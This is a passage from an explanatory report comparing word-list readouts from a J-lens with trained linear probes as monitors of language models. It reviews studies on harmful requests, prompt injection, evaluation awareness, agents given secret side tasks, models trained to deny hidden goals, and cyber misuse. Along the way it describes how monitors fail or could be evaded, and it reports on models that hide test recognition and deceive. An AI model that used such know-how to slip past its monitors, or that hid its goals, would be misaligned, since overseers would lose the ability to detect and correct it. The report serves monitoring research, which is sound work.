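An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests how much this could matter. For each of many concepts, they took the activation just before Claude answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, which gives a difference of means like the simple probe described above. They then approximated each result with a positively weighted sum of up to 16 token directions, which captured a median of only 6–7% of the variance. That small part still had most of the influence on what the model could report. When they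 used it to swap one concept for another, the new concept reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the remainder. The remainder may still help a classifier, but a short word list would miss most of it.

Labels also show how much each number varies within the harmful and harmless groups. Let D be the difference between the two groups' means. Let S be their covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers vary, and vary together, within each group. Assume that both groups have bell-shaped distributions with the same S. A direction g separates them by

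`separation = g·D / √(gᵀ S g)`

The numerator is the gap between the groups' average scores, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the scores within each group. The separation is largest when g = S⁻¹D, which gives more weight to numbers that vary little within a group. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that under these assumptions no other score has a higher AUROC, and that logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data. The AUROC is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the separation divided by √2.

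Suppose, with invented numbers, that each activation consists of two numbers, topic and style. The lens decodes topic to "poison", while style reflects a way of phrasing requests that no single token names. Harmful requests average one unit higher than harmless ones on both, so D = (1, 1). Within each group, topic has a variance of 4, style has a variance of 0.25, and the two are independent. The watchlist uses only topic, so its direction is (1, 0) and its separation is 1/2. The best probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of (0.25, 4) and a separation of 2.06.

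The table also includes two compromises: the plain difference of means and a regularised probe, (S + 2I)⁻¹D, where I is the identity matrix. Adding 2 to both variances makes the correction less extreme. The last two columns show what happens if one number stops differing between the groups after deployment, with the variances and weights unchanged.

| Direction | Weights (topic, style) | AUROC in training conditions | AUROC if style stops differing | AUROC if topic stops differing |
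| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watchlist | (1, 0) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Difference of means | (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Regularised probe | proportional to (3, 8) | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Best probe | (0.25, 4) | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

The best probe far outperforms the watchlist in training conditions but falls almost to chance if style stops being informative. The watchlist doesn't use style, so its AUROC stays at 0.64. If attackers avoid poison-related concepts but keep their style, the watchlist falls to chance, while the probe's performance barely drops.

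With an AUROC of 0.64, the watchlist would catch only about 3% of harmful requests at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless ones. The best probe would catch about 40% at the same false-positive rate.

The difference in style between attackers and ordinary users can disappear in two ways, which cause different failures at that same threshold. If attackers adopt the style of ordinary users, the probe's recall falls from 40% to about 1.4%. If ordinary users adopt the attackers' style, recall stays at 40% but the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 35%. The AUROC is 0.53 in both cases.

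Real probes have related problems. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in one direction, while "x is smaller than y" statements separated in the opposite direction. A probe fitted to one set could therefore score false statements in the other set above true ones. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, both sets separated in a common direction.

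*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes detected harmful requests clearly better than classifiers based on a prompt's words when the prompts were designed to defeat keyword matching. Much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, and a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another. Changing the model had less effect, since probes trained on a base model ranked prompts about as well on two later versions of it, although the direction associated with harm had rotated by up to 35 degrees.

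The formula for the best probe also assumes that the developer knows S. If there are fewer examples than numbers in the activation, the estimated S has no inverse, so S⁻¹D can't be computed. Sadeghi and Becker added a constant to every variance, as in the regularised probe above, and tested different constants in three models on truthfulness and sentiment. In their main tests, detection was best when the constant was between about a third and three times the average variance, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. Even when the constant equalled the average variance, correcting for variance turned the probe's direction 60 to 75 degrees away from the difference of means.

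Developers can also improve word directions without labelled examples. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) classified descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" by comparing their activations with those for class names such as "France". They then used only the class names to train a transformation that makes the activations for those names more distinct. It improved accuracy in 25 of 32 combinations of model and task. With LLaMA3-8B, accuracy rose from 84% to 94% on animals but fell from 83% to 80% on countries. These figures are for the best attention head in each case, and a developer would need labelled examples to find that head. Still, word directions seem to be weak partly because those for related words overlap, and a developer can reduce that overlap without labels.

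### What an alarm tells a reviewer

A watchlist alarm includes the flagged word and the layer and text position where it was detected. For example, a reviewer might see that "poison" ranked second at layer 30 while the model was processing "reservoir", and can check the conversation for a plan to poison a water supply. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, describes the J-lens as clearly useful for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them. The flagged word can also be ambiguous, as "fake" was in Anthropic's audits.

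A probe alarm is a score, such as 0.97. It means the activation lies well on the harmful side of the boundary, but it doesn't show why. A developer can add some detail by training a separate probe for each kind of harm, as Tillman and Mossing did for violence and harassment. A probe that scores every token also shows where in the answer the score rose. The reviewer still has to read the exchange to find out what caused the alarm.

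Finding the token directions closest to a probe's weights is not a reliable way to get a word from it, because the weights depend on how much each number varies as well as on how much it differs between the groups. In the invented example, the best probe gives style 16 times the weight of topic, although the groups differ equally on both. Multiplying the weights by S undoes the correction for variation and gives back the difference of means, (1, 1), which a lens could partly decode as "poison". But that word would describe the harmful training examples as a group, and the request that raised the alarm might have nothing to do with poison.

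## What have tests of watchlists and probes found?

Watchlists have separated harmful requests from benign look-alikes almost perfectly in some tests and little better than chance in others. Much of the difference comes from the words on the list. Words that express refusal or risk work well in models that have learned to refuse, while words for weapons, poisons and other concrete harms work much less well.

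Direct comparisons with trained probes are harder to find. Two studies ran lens readouts and probes on the same prompts, but one looked for signs that a model had recognised it was being tested, and the other for prompt injections. In the first, the best word list did slightly better than the best probe. In the second, a classifier trained on decoded words did about as well as a linear probe on one model and much worse on the other.

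### Refusal words work better than harm words

Prosvirnin and colleagues tested watchlists on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public collection of requests that a chatbot should refuse. For comparison, they used 320 harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary from XSTest and OKTest. They scored each prompt by counting the watchlist words among the top 100 J-lens tokens at its last position and summing the counts over layers.

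The main list has 170 words about refusal, risk and illegality, such as "cannot", "illegal", "dangerous" and "apologize". A separate list has 84 words for concrete harms and the means of causing them, such as "weapon", "explosive", "malware" and "poison". Another has 47 words that a model might use when it complies, such as "sure", "step" and "guide". The lists are multilingual and contain only tokens that appeared in these models' readouts.

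The table gives the AUROC for each list. The SafeRL model is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. The "abliterated" model is a version with the residual-stream direction that drives refusals removed.

| Model | Refusal and risk words | Harm words | Compliance words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.733 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3-4B SafeRL | 0.976 | 0.493 | 0.503 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.814 | 0.662 |
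| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.610 | 0.497 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.381 | 0.597 |
| Qwen3-4B abliterated | 0.593 | 0.526 | 0.838 |

The harm list is probably the closest to the watchlist most people would write, and it scores above 0.75 in only one model. In Qwen3-1.7B, harm words were more common for the harmless prompts than for the harmful ones. That may be because the harmless prompts contained many alarming words, and a lens can pick up a word just because it is in the prompt.

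Harm words were also rare. Gemma's 41 layers give 4,100 top tokens per prompt. For a harmful request, an average of 525 of these were on the main list, compared with 99 for a benign look-alike. For the harm list, the averages were 13.6 and 4.5. The main list is twice as long as the harm list, but that can't explain why it had so many more matches.

The main list probably succeeds partly because the lens reads the model just as it is about to start its answer. A model that is about to refuse will often say "cannot" or "illegal", so those words should rank highly in a J-lens readout. The list may therefore be detecting the coming refusal as much as the danger in the request.

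The abliterated model fits this explanation. It refused none of the harmful requests and averaged 18.5 hits on the main list for them, compared with 442 for the ordinary Qwen3-4B. The SafeRL model also fits. A search for standard refusal phrases found none in its answers, but it typically starts its answer to a harmful request by pointing out that the request is illegal, and "illegal" is on the list. Some models that scored well still gave harmful answers, so recognition doesn't guarantee refusal. But the watchlist was weakest in the one model that had lost its ability to refuse, where an operator would most need a monitor.

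The abliterated model's activations still differed between the harmful and harmless prompts. Compliance words separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.838. More of the harmful prompts may have asked for instructions, in which case words like "step" and "method" would reflect the form of the request and have little to do with harm. A probe trained on these prompts could pick up the same difference.

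Two of the other lists did surprisingly well. Words of evasion, such as "bypass", "conceal" and "stealth", beat the harm words in four of the six models. Hedging words, such as "usually" and "probably", were less common for harmful requests in all six, which few people would have predicted without first seeing labelled results. In Qwen3-8B their AUROC was 0.134, so a monitor that flagged a lack of hedging would have scored 0.866, compared with 0.733 for harm words.

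The scoring rule affected AUROC much less than the choice of words did. Replacing the plain count with a rank-discounted count changed the main list's AUROC by at most 0.007 in five models, but raised it from 0.593 to 0.635 in the abliterated model. Prosvirnin and colleagues also tested quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Eight-bit weights changed the AUROC by no more than about 0.01. Four-bit weights lowered it by 0.04 in Qwen3-1.7B and raised it by 0.09 in the abliterated model, perhaps because the rounding partly undid the edit that had removed the refusal direction.

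### Small models often score near chance

Mosafer (2026), in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, ran a similar test on much smaller models (135 million to 1.5 billion parameters). It used the same 313 harmful requests and the 250 harmless prompts from XSTest. Each model had a base version, trained only to predict text, and a tuned version, trained further to follow instructions. Mosafer wrote new English word lists and used the rank-discounted count. The AUROCs below are averages over three to five fittings of the lens.

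| Model | Refusal words, base | Refusal words, tuned | Harm words, base | Harm words, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.697 | 0.581 | 0.539 | 0.400 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.485 | 0.467 | 0.562 | 0.362 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.665 | 0.564 | 0.530 | 0.561 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.530 | 0.790 | 0.520 | 0.636 |

Only the tuned 1.5B model comes near the results of Prosvirnin and colleagues, and it still falls short of the 0.895 they found for Qwen3-1.7B. The two models are about the same size, so size can't fully explain the gap. The models come from different generations, and a list of English words misses danger words that a Qwen model decodes into Chinese. Mosafer also fitted the lens differently, measuring an activation's effect only at its own position and not at later ones.

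If refusal words mostly detect a coming refusal, tuning should raise their scores, because base models have little training in refusing. Tuning raised the score by 0.26 in the 1.5B model but lowered it in the other three. In six of the eight models, compliance words separated harmful from harmless prompts better than refusal words did, with an AUROC of up to 0.858. The abliterated model showed the same pattern, which again suggests that the two sets of prompts differ in more than harmfulness.

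The results also depended on the random seed used to fit the lens. Mosafer refitted each lens with different seeds and got standard deviations of up to 0.15 in the AUROC for refusal words. For the base 360M model, that is ten times the distance between its average AUROC and 0.5. Prosvirnin and colleagues' confidence intervals account only for the choice of prompts, so they don't show how much refitting the lens would change the larger models' scores.

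### Judging what each decoded word is doing

A fixed list that includes "credentials" flags the word both when an attacker wants to steal them and when the model is advising someone to protect them. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the list with a language model that judges each decoded word in the context of the prompt.

The method takes the top 20 J-lens tokens at each layer, at four positions spread through the model's answer. The judge receives the prompt, the type of hazard and one token, but not the answer or the identity of the model that produced it. It first rates whether the token names something concrete and relevant to the prompt. In a second pass, it classifies the token as naming a harmful goal, a means of causing harm, recognition of a hazard, a safety measure or a benign alternative, or as having no clear role. Only harmful goals and means of causing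 harm count towards the score.

Human annotators checked a sample of the relevance ratings and confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms. That check didn't cover the roles, which are harder to judge and are the main reason for using the method.

Yang and colleagues compared models with different training histories. For each of three sizes of Qwen1.5, they gave one copy safety training and trained another on 1,000 harmful answers before giving it the same safety training. Afterwards, both copies gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.5% of 320 test requests, but the copies first trained on harmful answers generally had more harmful goals and means in their readouts.

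The readouts had detected a difference between the two copies that their refusals did not show, and this difference mattered when both received more harmful training. After 200 examples, the 4B model with the harmful history gave harmful answers to 45% of the requests, compared with 33% for the other copy.

The signal was small, though. In the 4B model, which had the largest gap, the harmful history added an average of 0.106 qualifying tokens to each 20-token readout, or about one extra token in every nine or ten readouts. The gap was positive in 21 of the 24 combinations of model size and hazard type. For the 7B model, it was negative on cyber abuse and on abuse aimed at people's identity.

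The J-lens gave larger gaps than the logit lens on the same activations. In one training run at each model size, the gaps from the smallest model to the largest were 0.111, 0.121 and 0.100 with the J-lens, and −0.006, 0.052 and 0.035 with the logit lens.

Yang and colleagues didn't compare harmful prompts with benign ones, so these figures don't directly measure how well the method would pick out a harmful request. They do raise a problem for flagging harm words, because the tokens came from answers in which the model nearly always refused safely. In two of the published cases, "credentials" and "phishing" appeared in the readouts while the 4B model refused. After the extra harmful training, the same prompts produced unsafe answers containing those words. The researchers selected these cases as illustrations, but the cases show that a harm word can appear in a readout whether or not the model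 goes on to help.

### Word lists and probes for evaluation awareness

Researchers were using classifiers and lenses on the same hidden states before the J-lens existed. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Findings of EMNLP, 2024), Zhou, Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to show that early layers already separate malicious inputs from normal ones, and used the logit lens to follow how later layers turn that difference into a refusal. They did not compare the two methods as detectors.

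Donnelly and colleagues did make that comparison for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Labels were hard to get because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. They therefore trained a Qwen model to put § in its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be an evaluation, and not to mention this in its reasoning. The training started with about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that behave this way.

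The researchers then used the symbol to label each prompt, and its frequency generally changed with context as they intended. When the system prompt said that the model was not being evaluated, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on each of 14 test sets. When the system prompt said that the model was being evaluated, the symbol usually became much more common.

Each detector had to predict from earlier activations whether the model would write the symbol. The researchers built every detector on the original Qwen model and then applied it to the retrained one, so none had learned what the symbol meant. Four of the ten probes were differences between mean activations on prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The other six were trained on sentences from the original model's reasoning, which another language model had labelled by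 whether they showed awareness of a test.

The 22 J-lens readouts used different word lists and corrections. The most successful readout took more than 40 words about evaluation, such as "exam", "benchmark" and "graded", and subtracted 23 about deployment, such as "customer", "production" and "genuine". The researchers also rebuilt a two-word list from Anthropic's J-lens work, "fictional" and "simulation", and used it with 100 unrelated control words, such as "bicycle" and "kettle".

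Both methods did best at the last token before the model began its reasoning. The AUROCs at that position were:

| Test set | Best probe | Long word lists | Anthropic's list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.676 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.542 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test-like cues) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.519 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.446 |
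| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.531 |

The choice of words for the watchlist affected scores more than the choice between a watchlist and a probe. The long lists beat Anthropic's list by 0.19 but the best probe by only 0.06, and that probe did better on the reasoning tasks. A third method, in which a specially trained language model answers questions about an activation, reached a median of 0.632.

The lead of 0.06 is also less certain because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best of the 22 readouts using these same test results. Even if all 22 were useless, the best would usually score above 0.5 by luck. They picked the best probe the same way, but from only ten candidates, and they chose each probe's layer using separate data. A fair estimate would require picking one readout and one probe on some prompts and testing them on others.

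The same word lists kept a higher median than the same probe under other system prompt settings. They led by about 0.02 when the model had no added system prompt, 0.02 when it was told about deployment and 0.08 when it was told about an evaluation. This is only a partial check, because these runs reused the same prompts and so don't rule out a lucky match between the lists and the test sets. The lists scored between 0.49 and 0.59 on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA, three other test sets that had enough answers of both kinds under some of the system prompts.

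The researchers also measured how well a probe could score by chance. They took 12 directions unrelated to evaluation and chose a layer for each as they had for the real probes. At the same position, the 95th percentile of these directions' scores was 0.692, higher than the best probe's 0.661, so an irrelevant direction could do as well as the probe. This baseline doesn't measure what an arbitrary pair of word lists would score, so we can't tell from it whether 0.717 is a real success.

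One probe reached a median of 0.687 at the first token of the user's message. But on the reasoning tasks, that token was always "Answer" or "Make", and the word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Almost any reading of that position could therefore appear to detect evaluation awareness on those tasks.

A direction can also influence a behaviour without predicting it. One of the probes came from 16 pairs of prompts about users and evaluators. Adding its direction to the model's activations raised the share of WildChat answers containing the symbol from 15% to 38%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 1%. As a detector on the same conversations, the probe scored 0.477, slightly worse than guessing.

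These results don't settle how well harm monitors work. The symbol mostly tracked whether a prompt looked like an exam. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used in safety research. Evaluation is also unusually easy to capture in a word list, because many words name it directly and it has a natural opposite, deployment.

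The probes were also at a disadvantage. They were trained on explicit statements about tests, or on prompts that announced one, and then used to detect when a retrained model recognized a test without saying so. A developer would normally train a harm probe on examples of the target harm in the model being monitored. The experiment shows how word lists compare with probes when such examples are unavailable.

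### A classifier on words against a probe on activations

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* comes closer to giving the two methods equal information. Two researchers at Operant AI tested five prompt-injection detectors on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. For each model, they used 2,000 attacks hidden in outside text and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same format. An attack might be a support ticket containing an instruction to reveal the model's system prompt.

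The J-lens detector is the logistic regression on decoded words, trained on 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts. The other detectors were:

- **PIShield**, a linear probe on the activation at the last prompt token, also trained on 680 pairs.
- **The Dong exposure probe**, a linear probe on the activation just before the answer. It learned from records of AI agents at work, labelled by whether the latest tool result contained an injection.
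- **Attention Tracker**, which measures how far the model's attention has moved from the user's task to the outside text.
- **Role Confusion**, which uses probes trained to recognise the source of a message and scores how much the outside text resembles a system message internally.

The table gives each detector's AUROC for all attacks, for the attacks the model obeyed, and for those it didn't. All three use the same harmless prompts.

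| Detector | Qwen, all | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, all | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J-lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Dong exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
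| Role Confusion | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |

The J-lens detector and PIShield are the most comparable, since both are logistic regressions trained on the same number of pairs with the same kind of label. On Qwen, their confidence intervals overlap. On Gemma, PIShield leads by 0.22, even though the J-lens detector also had access to the first 20 tokens of the model's answer. At least on Gemma, reducing the activations to attack-related words seems to have discarded information that a probe could use.

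But a trained probe won't always beat a word-based detector. On Gemma, the exposure probe scored slightly below the J-lens detector and 0.25 below PIShield. It was trained on agent transcripts and tested on a different prompt format, whereas PIShield was trained directly to distinguish clean prompts from injected ones. The two probes have the same mathematical form, so much of the gap probably comes from their training data, layers and exact reading positions.

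A more worrying result for watchlists is that the J-lens detector was better at spotting failed attacks than successful ones, and on Gemma its score for successful attacks was close to chance. PIShield showed the same pattern, while the other three detectors did better on successful attacks. A likely explanation is that words such as "fake" and "injection" appear when the model has detected the attack, and a model that detects an attack is more likely to resist it. The refusal words that Prosvirnin and colleagues tested may have a similar weakness.

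Differences in wording could also explain some of this. The researchers strengthened some failed attacks by adding a sentence that told the model to treat the hidden instruction as the controlling request. These rewritten attacks made up 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen and 234 of the 569 on Gemma. A detector could therefore respond to the wording of the successful attacks as well as to their effect on the model.

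A developer who cares mainly about successful attacks can train a probe on labels for success. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* cites BASIS, a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues that did this with probes that read attention. A probe trained to detect injections did so perfectly, but its scores predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707, while a probe trained on success averaged 0.953. It is harder to build a watchlist for successful attacks, because there is no obvious word for an instruction that the model has accepted without suspicion.

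### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

The most useful comparison for someone choosing a harm monitor would be how many harmful requests an untrained watchlist and a supervised probe each catch at the same false-positive rate, but none of the results above includes it. Prosvirnin and colleagues ran their lists on harmful requests but didn't test a linear probe on them, so there is no probe score to compare with their 0.979.

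AUROC gives only a rough idea of what that comparison would show. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier example of topic and style, the two lists tested on Qwen3-8B would perform as follows:

| List | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal and risk words | 0.979 | 71% | 42% |
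| Harm words | 0.733 | 7% | 1% |

Real word counts are unlikely to follow such neat curves, especially for harm words, which are often absent. The false-positive rates here are also for benign look-alikes. Ordinary conversations contain fewer alarming words, so the same threshold might raise fewer false alarms on them while catching just as many harmful requests.

A proper test would set thresholds for the watchlist and the probe on ordinary traffic, then run both on the same harmful requests, without adjusting the word list after seeing the results. It would also report results separately for the requests that the model answers, because a monitor adds little if it catches only requests the model would refuse anyway.

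## Does a watchlist need no labelled data, and how much does a probe need?

A watchlist needs no labelled examples to set its weights, which come from the word list, the lens and the model, but labelled examples can influence all the other choices its builder makes. A probe needs labels from the start. Several hundred can be enough for a useful one. For example, the PIShield probe for prompt injections scored 0.935 on Gemma after training on 680 pairs of prompts. In the largest studies, probes were still improving after more than 100,000 labelled examples, although for linear probes the last gains were tiny.

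### What each monitor needs

| | Watchlist monitor | Linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | A list of words | Labelled harmful and harmless examples |
| Unlabelled text | None for a logit lens, 10 to 1,000 passages for a J-lens | None |
| Layers and positions | A rule fixed in advance, or trials on labelled examples | Usually trials on labelled examples |
| Scoring rule or training settings | A rule fixed in advance, or trials on labelled examples | Usually trials on labelled examples |
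| Threshold | Ordinary traffic without the harmful cases | Ordinary traffic without the harmful cases |

Both monitors need a little labelling to set the threshold. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten harmful requests, and a good monitor will rank them at the top. To set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, someone has to read roughly the top twenty requests and remove the harmful ones, or the threshold will be too high.

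### How labelled examples influence a watchlist

Prosvirnin and colleagues' word list contains only token forms that appeared in the readouts of the models they tested. This pruning is harmless by itself, because removing a word that never appears can't change a count on those readouts. But someone who studies the readouts may also notice and add useful words they wouldn't have thought of, such as a Chinese word for "illegal". If they can see which readouts come from harmful prompts, they are learning from labels, even though no algorithm is fitting weights.

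Comparing finished lists uses labels more directly. In the evaluation-awareness test by Donnelly and colleagues, longer lists raised the median AUROC by almost 0.2, but they used the same labels to identify the best list and to score it. This can inflate a result more when there are fewer test cases. If 22 independent lists were all useless, the best of them would score about 0.61 on average with 50 positive and 50 negative cases, and about 0.52 with 1,000 of each. Donnelly and colleagues' confidence intervals are narrow enough that this kind of luck probably explains only a few hundredths of the gain. They took the range of layers from earlier work on the J-lens, so their labels did not affect that choice.

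Prosvirnin and colleagues argue that AUROC is robust to changes in the word list, and that careful additions matter less the broader the list already is. That may be true of adding a few words to a list of 170, but the evaluation-awareness test shows that replacing the list can matter a lot.

A watchlist is strictly zero-shot only if its builder fixes the words, lens, layers and scoring rule before seeing any labelled results. Trying several versions on labelled validation cases is sensible, and it should take far fewer labels than training a probe, because the builder is only choosing one of 22 lists, not fitting thousands of weights. But the result is a lightly supervised monitor, and its builder needs fresh cases to measure how well it works.

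### When does a probe overtake simpler methods?

A developer without labels can also ask a model whether a text is harmful. Tillman and Mossing used this as the baseline for their probes. They asked GPT-4o whether a passage contained violence or harassment and compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". Linear probes could beat this baseline, but only with enough training data.

The method that needed the least labelled data combined a question with a probe. Tillman and Mossing put the question after the passage and trained the probe on the activation at the end of the question. This helped most when labelled examples were scarce, perhaps because the question leads the model to gather the relevant information in one place. Putting between 1 and 32 labelled examples in the prompt didn't help, and for violence and harassment, more examples tended to make the results worse.

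They also tried a method that barely uses labels. It takes the difference in activations between the passages in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It uses labels only to decide which end of that direction counts as harmful. The method never beat asking the model directly.

The baseline was weakest on wrong answers to factual questions, where all the probes did much better. These questions came from a set designed to be hard for GPT-4o, so the model may have been bad at judging its own answers. Tillman and Mossing also note that they put little effort into wording the baseline's prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering, so with a better prompt, a probe could need more labels to beat the baseline.

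For word lists, a simple calculation shows what determines the crossover. Suppose an activation has d independent numbers, each with a variance of 1, and the means of the harmful and harmless groups are a distance δ apart. A developer averages n examples of each kind and uses the difference as the probe's weights. The true difference has a squared length of δ². Sampling error adds about 2/n for each of the d numbers, and this part of the weights is pure noise. The probe's separation, the gap between the groups' average scores in standard deviations, is then about

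`separation ≈ δ / √(1 + 2d / (nδ²))`

The table converts this to AUROC for three invented cases. The two activation columns use δ = 3. The last column is for a classifier that uses ten lens scores instead of the whole activation, and its δ is only 1.5 because the listed words miss part of the difference between the groups.

| Examples of each kind | Activation, d = 5,120 | Activation, d = 100 | Ten lens scores |
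| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

With 5,120 numbers, the probe needs roughly 110 examples of each kind to overtake a watchlist with an AUROC of 0.73, which is about what harm words scored on Qwen3-8B. It needs about 4,200 to overtake a watchlist that scores 0.97. With 100 numbers, it needs only a handful of examples to beat the weaker watchlist and about 80 to beat the stronger one. The estimates for 5,120 numbers are probably too high, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others and a regularised probe can exploit this. Either way, the number of labels a probe needs depends heavily on how good the watchlist is.

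### Small gains from 150,000 examples of lying

The clearest evidence on large datasets for linear probes comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). They trained probes to detect statements that a model has reason to believe are false, using FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, or "families".

They tested the probes on AI agents that had a harmless task and, in half the runs, secret instructions to do something else as well, such as moving money. After each step, they appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and an answer. The monitor's score was the difference between the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes".

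The table shows how much AUROC rose when the training set grew from 39,000 examples to 152,980. The linear probe averages six logistic regressions, each using one layer at one token. The MLP version replaces each regression with a small neural network. The other two probes combine many tokens and layers. EFC uses averages and covariances of the activations, and the axial probe is a small transformer.

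| Probe | Qwen3.5-397B | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | +0.003 | +0.007 | +0.004 |
| MLP | +0.006 | +0.175 | +0.005 |
| EFC | +0.007 | +0.002 | +0.0005 |
| Axial | +0.010 | +0.026 | +0.004 |

Every figure is positive, so the probes may still have been improving. But nearly four times as much data raised the linear probe's AUROC by less than 0.01, and on two of the three models the confidence interval for that gain includes zero. The one large gain, for the MLP on Kimi K3, may have occurred because the researchers chose the training settings on Qwen, and these suited that combination poorly.

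Drawing examples from more families didn't help much either. With 39,000 examples, going from 14 families to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

More complex probes did much better on FIBS. On held-out examples with Qwen3.5-397B, the axial probe scored 0.998 and the linear probe 0.925. Their advantage was much smaller on the agents, where all four probe types scored within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where the axial and EFC probes scored 0.98 and the linear probe 0.89.

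The best probe on Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.987, against 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In another test, the researchers questioned eight models trained to deny a hidden goal. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, and the model's own preference between the two answers scored 0.913, so for a typical model in that test, the developer learned nothing more from the labels than from questioning the model.

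### A million labels for cyber misuse

Data made a larger difference in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a probe to detect harmful hacking in long agent sessions run by Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 weights that updates a running summary of the session at every token.

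The training set contains 52,387 sessions, divided into 1,041,072 labelled chunks that each cover one request, action or explanation. The researchers trained probes on sets ranging from 10 chunks to the full set, and accuracy kept rising without a clear plateau. With 10,000 chunks, a simpler network that scores each token separately did about as well as the recurrent one. The recurrent probe needed more data to do better at locating harm within a session. The comparison didn't include a linear probe, so it doesn't show that one would benefit from a million labels.

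At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the full probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, which read the text with a detailed policy in its prompt but had no training for the task, caught 72.7%. The researchers also ran the probe on recordings of an automated attacker's 1,282 successes against Beam, out of 15,507 attempts. The probe flagged 1,195 of these successes, mostly before the answer began, but the attacker had no chance to adapt to it.

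The probe lost some of its advantage on material unlike its training data. On single requests about hacking techniques, Kimi K3 and two other prompted models were slightly better than the probe at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when false-positive rates were below 10%.

A language model judge supplied all the labels. It worked through a fixed sequence of policy questions, using several calls per chunk, and left a chunk unlabelled if its uncertainty could change the verdict. The test labels came from the same process, so the 93.1% measures agreement with this judge. The probe had a million of the judge's decisions to learn from, while Kimi K3 had none. But the judge also made mistakes that counted against the probe. When the researchers inspected chunks from harmful sessions that the probe had flagged but the judge had labelled harmless, many appeared to be harmful.

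Alfano and colleagues also tested whether labelling each chunk separately helps, by training matched probes on chunk labels and on a single label per session. The table shows one of the three pairs, and the other two gave the same pattern. The scores are AUROC restricted to false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that chance is still 0.5.

| Training labels | Harmful requests | Harmful assistance | Whole sessions |
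| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per session | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

Chunk labels matter if the monitor has to interrupt a session at the right moment. If it only has to select sessions for later review, one label per session works slightly better and requires about 52,000 judgements instead of a million, though the labeller still has to read the whole session for each one.

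### Can synthetic examples replace real ones?

Both studies relied heavily on artificial data. Hollinsworth and colleagues built 76% of FIBS by adding questions to existing datasets. For example, after a conversation in which the assistant had lied, they added "Did you answer accurately?" and then either "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is another lie and "No" is honest, so one conversation yields an example of each without new human labels. Using Claude Fable 5 as the reference, they estimated that 0.74% of the final labels were wrong. Models other than the agents wrote nearly all the transcripts, yet probes trained on them worked on the agents' own behaviour.

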